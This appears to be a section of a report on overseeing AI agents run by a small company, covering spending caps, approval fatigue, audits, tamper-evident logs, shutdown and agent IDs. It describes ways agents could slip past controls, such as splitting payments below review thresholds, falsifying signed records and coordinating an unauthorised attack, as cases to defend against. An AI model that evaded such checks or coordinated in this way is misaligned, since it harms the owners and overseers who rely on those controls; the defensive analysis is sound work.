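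Next, the owner names a person to be accountable for the agents. Chan and colleagues propose that every agent have at least one such person, and that the people who deal with the agent, or a mediator, be able to find out who it is. This person needs the passwords to stop the agents, time to supervise them and a deputy to cover holidays.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that overseers should have the expertise to judge the work and shouldn't benefit from approving it. An owner who keeps the profits does benefit, so in a one-person company an outside bookkeeper could at least do the audits.

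### Spending limits and the payments nobody reads

Some banking services already sell payment limits enforced by the bank's software. Arvanaghi writes that Meow's customers can switch wires and ordinary bank transfers on or off separately, and set caps per transaction and per day. Sensitive actions require approval through a secure link, and typing "yes" in the chat isn't enough. These are a vendor's claims, but a limit in the bank's software has an advantage over one in the agent's instructions because it still applies if the agent loses track of it.

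If the owner has to approve every payment above $500, and 20 of the company's 1,000 daily payments exceed that, reviewing them at three minutes each takes him an hour a day. The other 980 go out without review and, at up to $500 each, could in theory total $490,000 a day. An agent could also pay a fraudulent supplier $10,000 in 25 unreviewed payments of $400. This could happen even if the agent wasn't trying to evade the rule, since the supplier might have asked for instalments.

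A limit on total spending closes most of this gap. If the 980 smaller payments average $40, they normally total $39,200 a day. A cap of $45,000 a day on unapproved payments would leave room for a busy day and limit the extra loss on a normal day to $5,800. The cap has to cover the whole company, not each sub-agent. A monthly cap would also help, because a leak of $5,000 a day would cost $150,000 in a month without reaching the daily limit.

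Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold. They propose changing the triggers and hiding them from the agents, as in a financial audit. The owner of the receipts company could do this easily by having the payment software add a few randomly chosen payments under $500 to his daily list.

### Approvals and why they become routine

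The owner should require approval only for actions that are large or hard to undo, such as signing a lease or deleting customer records. The usual objection is that people soon stop reading what they approve, and there is good evidence that they do.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

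Anthropic sells that automated check. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, so an owner guarding his own money would probably do better. But neither fact easily explains the fall from 17% to 5%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. In its example, a system that asks for approval of everything protects less than one that asks five times, because by the three-hundredth request the reviewer just clicks "Approve".

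Anthropic also found that users of its coding agent approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most individual requests are harmless, so the 97% alone is weak evidence, but the contrast still suggests that people think harder about a plan. The owner might do better to approve a week's advertising plan than forty advertisements one by one.

He could also set rules in advance, but these worked less well than one might expect when Yan tested them. There, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, and another relied on a model to review them. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

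The group with standing rules blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group with the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them anyway. People in this group approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. Rules therefore help most when the owner is willing to write "never".

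People did slightly better than the model in Yan's study but far worse in Anthropic's. The tasks may explain much of the difference, since Yan's participants judged 18 everyday actions, while many of Anthropic's testers faced long runs of technical commands. For a company's payments, it seems sensible to have software check everything and send a person a short list of payments to review.

The wording of an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traced 105 of 290 reports partly to problems with users' review. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do. A payment request should show who gets the money, what it is for, whether the company has paid them before and whether it could get the money back. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research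 showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the system carries out, so the approval should cover only the exact payee and amount in the request.

Attackers may also exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. Spending caps and "never" rules offer some protection because they work even when nobody is paying attention.

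### Limits on starting sub-agents

Besides limiting each sub-agent's permissions, the owner needs to limit how many sub-agents the lead agent starts, how long they run and whether they may start others. The receipts company might allow ten at a time, each for no more than a day, and bar them from starting their own. The software that starts the agents should enforce these limits, since the lead agent could lose track of a limit in its instructions.

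METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an unauthorised attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July. This shows that groups of agents can coordinate without permission, and checking each agent separately could miss such coordination. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for an agent that suddenly starts creating new agents faster, and automatically isolating the group when that happens.

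### Records the agents cannot change

Delaware's draft would have the agent sign a record of each action, but the agent could still sign a false record or leave actions out. Records kept by the systems that carry out the actions, such as the bank's list of payments and the email service's copies of messages, are more reliable.

A company can also put a program called a proxy between its agents and their tools. Yan built one that identifies what kind of action a tool performs, then forwards the request, blocks it or asks the user. A proxy like this could log every request, regardless of how the agent described it. On 100 tools it hadn't seen before, Yan's proxy agreed with human labellers on the main action 90% of the time, but on the complete set of actions only 69% of the time. It relied on each tool's own description, so a misleading description could have made it misclassify the tool.

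Tomašev and colleagues propose making tampering visible with a log in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before. If somebody alters Tuesday's entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next entry. An agent that controlled the whole file could still hide the change by recalculating all the later fingerprints. The owner can prevent this by sending the latest fingerprint to his accountant every evening.

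### What a random audit finds

Suppose the receipts company logs 10,000 acts in a period and 20 are improper. An auditor checks a random 5%, or 500 acts. Each improper act has a 95% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that all 20 do is about 0.95^20, or 36%. The auditor therefore has about a 64% chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 95%, she would have to check about 1,400 acts.

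Sampling is better at catching repeated misconduct than a single disastrous act. If the agents commit 20 improper acts in every period, four consecutive audits have about a 98% chance of finding at least one. But if they commit only one, and it ruins the company, a single audit has a 5% chance of including it and would happen too late to prevent the damage.

The 64% also depends on the auditor recognising every improper act she sees. If she recognises only half of them, the figure falls to about 40%. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* explains that recognising them is difficult because the information needed to judge an action may be somewhere else. In Kolt's start-up, for example, a log entry might show that an agent copied a web page, but the auditor would need the website's terms to know whether that was allowed. An email telling a supplier that a rival charges $1.00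 looks normal until she sees the invoice for $1.35.

For each act in the sample, the auditor therefore needs:

- the instruction the agent was following, and the scope and permissions in force at the time
- the documents behind any factual claim, such as invoices, contracts and test results
- the other acts in the same matter, including those of other agents
- enough knowledge of the business and the law to see what is wrong, or someone to ask.

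This makes the audit slower. At one minute per act, 500 acts take a little over eight hours, and at five minutes they take about 42 hours. It may be better to concentrate on the riskiest work. If all 20 improper acts were among 1,000 refund decisions, a sample of 500 of them would almost certainly include at least one. The owner could also add a few invented violations to the sample to measure how many the auditor catches, much as Anthropic's experimenters did with their testers.

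### Shutting down and winding up

Stopping the lead agent may leave its sub-agents running. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a reliable shutdown requires a record of every process an agent has started or delegated. They also want a safe way to restart in case of a false alarm.

At the receipts company, the named person would first block payments at the bank. She would then cancel the agents' passwords and keys, stop the servers and scheduled jobs, and watch the logs for an hour to see whether anything was still active. None of these steps relies on the agents obeying her. She should practise on an ordinary working day, because a rehearsal may turn up a forgotten advertising account that is still charging the card.

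Some of the damage may be reversible through what Chan and colleagues call "rollbacks", such as restoring altered records or reversing a payment. But nobody can recall a secret that an agent has emailed to a competitor. Easy rollbacks could also make owners careless, so Chan and colleagues suggest that users might pay a premium or bear part of each loss, as with insurance.

If the company closes for good, people have to refund customers, pay suppliers and staff, file the last tax return and delete or hand over customers' data. The plan should list who does each job, and the company should set aside money for the work. If winding up takes two months at $8,000 a month, the company needs a reserve of $16,000 that its agents can't spend.

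### Identifying the agent as well as the company

All these measures work from inside the company or its bank. A supplier can look up the receipts company but can't tell which agent is sending the messages, or whether the owner recently replaced an honest model with a dishonest one.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one running copy with its own history. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up that aircraft's maintenance record. The ID would carry or link to the system's documentation, its past incidents and the IDs of any agents that created it or that it created. Part of the ID would change with the underlying model, so a supplier could notice if the model was switched.

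A model's version number isn't enough on its own because agents from the same release share it, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out. The supplier also needs a global identifier. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes global identifiers, which work anywhere on the internet, from local ones, which have meaning only within one organisation's systems.

In one case Chan and colleagues imagine, an agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps through different providers, to make scam phone calls. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links to the first agent and then to its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might also find the user by tracing internet addresses, but more slowly.

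An agent's ID helps a victim get compensation only if it leads to a legal person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* uses the term "identity binding" for verifying the identity of a person or company and linking the agent to that identity. The name needn't be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when, for example, a victim needs it to get compensation.

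Agent IDs have several weaknesses. Someone could forge an ID or attach a genuine one to a different agent, though digital signatures make both harder. A user can break the link between two agents by copying instructions from one to the other by hand. People who run their own agents may not issue them IDs. If ID records leaked, competitors could also see an honest company's dealings.

A certificate attached to an ID may also be unreliable. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them. Chan and colleagues cite research that found its certified sites less trustworthy than uncertified ones. An agent's safety certificate would be trustworthy only if someone also checked the certifier.

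### Proposals for whole markets of agents

The market proposals come from researchers at Google DeepMind and their colleagues, and apply to agents that trade mainly with other agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, call such a market a sandbox economy. It is "permeable" if money and problems can pass between it and the human economy. They expect a large, permeable sandbox economy to emerge by accident unless somebody designs it differently. As a warning, they cite the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden fall in share prices.

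One proposal has three tiers of oversight. AI monitors would watch trades as they happen, and a second automated system would put temporary holds on suspicious accounts and collect the records. Human experts would decide only the hardest or most serious cases. The law might also forbid trade with unregistered agents, which would help enforce registration. The proposal would start with small pilots, such as agents that manage a university campus's energy supply.

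In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a group of cooperating agents that no single developer has tested as a whole. They propose four layers of protection: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside law and insurance. They expect each layer to fail sometimes but hope the failures won't coincide.

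Under the market rules, an agent could enter only with an ID linked to a verified legal owner. The same rule would cover agents made by other agents. This would make entry hard for a company without members. "Circuit breakers" would respond to warning signs, such as a burst of transactions, by first slowing part of the market or making trade there more expensive. In an emergency, they would pause all non-essential activity.

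Agents would also deposit a bond before taking on high-risk work. The receipts company might put down $5,000 before doing another firm's bookkeeping, and lose it to the client if an independent AI overseer found its agent negligent. The client would get paid without going to court, but only up to $5,000. The arrangement also depends on the overseer's judgement, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people or agents could manipulate AI judges.

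They also acknowledge that safety checks cost money, so careless agents may undercut careful ones unless customers will pay more for a certificate. Another problem they raise is that whoever runs the market's central systems could abuse or lose control of them. A shop like Andon Market, which deals mostly with people, would fall outside much of this scheme.

### What exists and what is only proposed

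| Measure | Status in 2026 | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Written scope, named person, shutdown practice | Any owner can adopt them now | Ordinary business practice |
| Payment switches and spending caps | On sale | Arvanaghi's description of his own firm's product |
| Human approval of each act | Common in agent software | Experiments by Anthropic and Yan, without real payments |
| Automated review of each act | In use in coding tools | The same two experiments, with different results |
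| Rules set in advance | In use in coding tools | Yan found them weaker than approving each act |
| Logs that reveal tampering | The techniques exist | Developed for other computer systems |
| IDs for individual agents | Proposed | Imagined cases |
| Bonds, circuit breakers and three-tier oversight for agent markets | Proposed | Comparisons with financial markets |

Measures that a single owner can adopt are much further along than those that need many firms to cooperate. One reason, according to Chan and colleagues, is that a company benefits from oversight and rollbacks even if nobody else uses them, while an ID is useless until other firms recognise it. Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their measures still need to be developed.

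### Cost, relocation and harmless businesses

Small firms may not pay for audits. An owner can take the early measures, writing a scope and setting bank limits, in an afternoon. A small audit is also quick. If a firm logs 200 acts a month and four are improper, checking a random 50 of the 200 takes about four hours at five minutes each and has roughly a 69% chance of including at least one improper act. *Distributional AGI Safety* would make disclosure rules lighter for small firms and let insurers refuse those without adequate controls. Owners who don't care about the harm they cause won't audit voluntarily, so a bank or insurer would have to require it.

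Strict rules in one state could drive firms to register in another, as LoPucki warned. A firm that moves must still follow the consumer laws of the states where it sells, and a bank can require a spending cap wherever the firm is registered. But a firm that sells online for stablecoins could avoid banks. Tomašev and colleagues call for international standards that leave no safe havens, but they don't explain how to get every country to agree.

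Heavy rules could also burden harmless businesses. An agent that sells $5 knitting patterns doesn't need an outside auditor or a bond. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al.) would concentrate ID requirements on large payments and on services that let an agent contact people. It would still let agents without IDs use those services, perhaps with tighter limits. A company's size is a poor guide to which rules it needs, because a firm with $200 in the bank could still send a million misleading emails. Basing the rules on what the agents have permission to do makes more sense. The knitting-pattern seller would then face stricter rules only if its owner let the agent write to strangers or move large sums.
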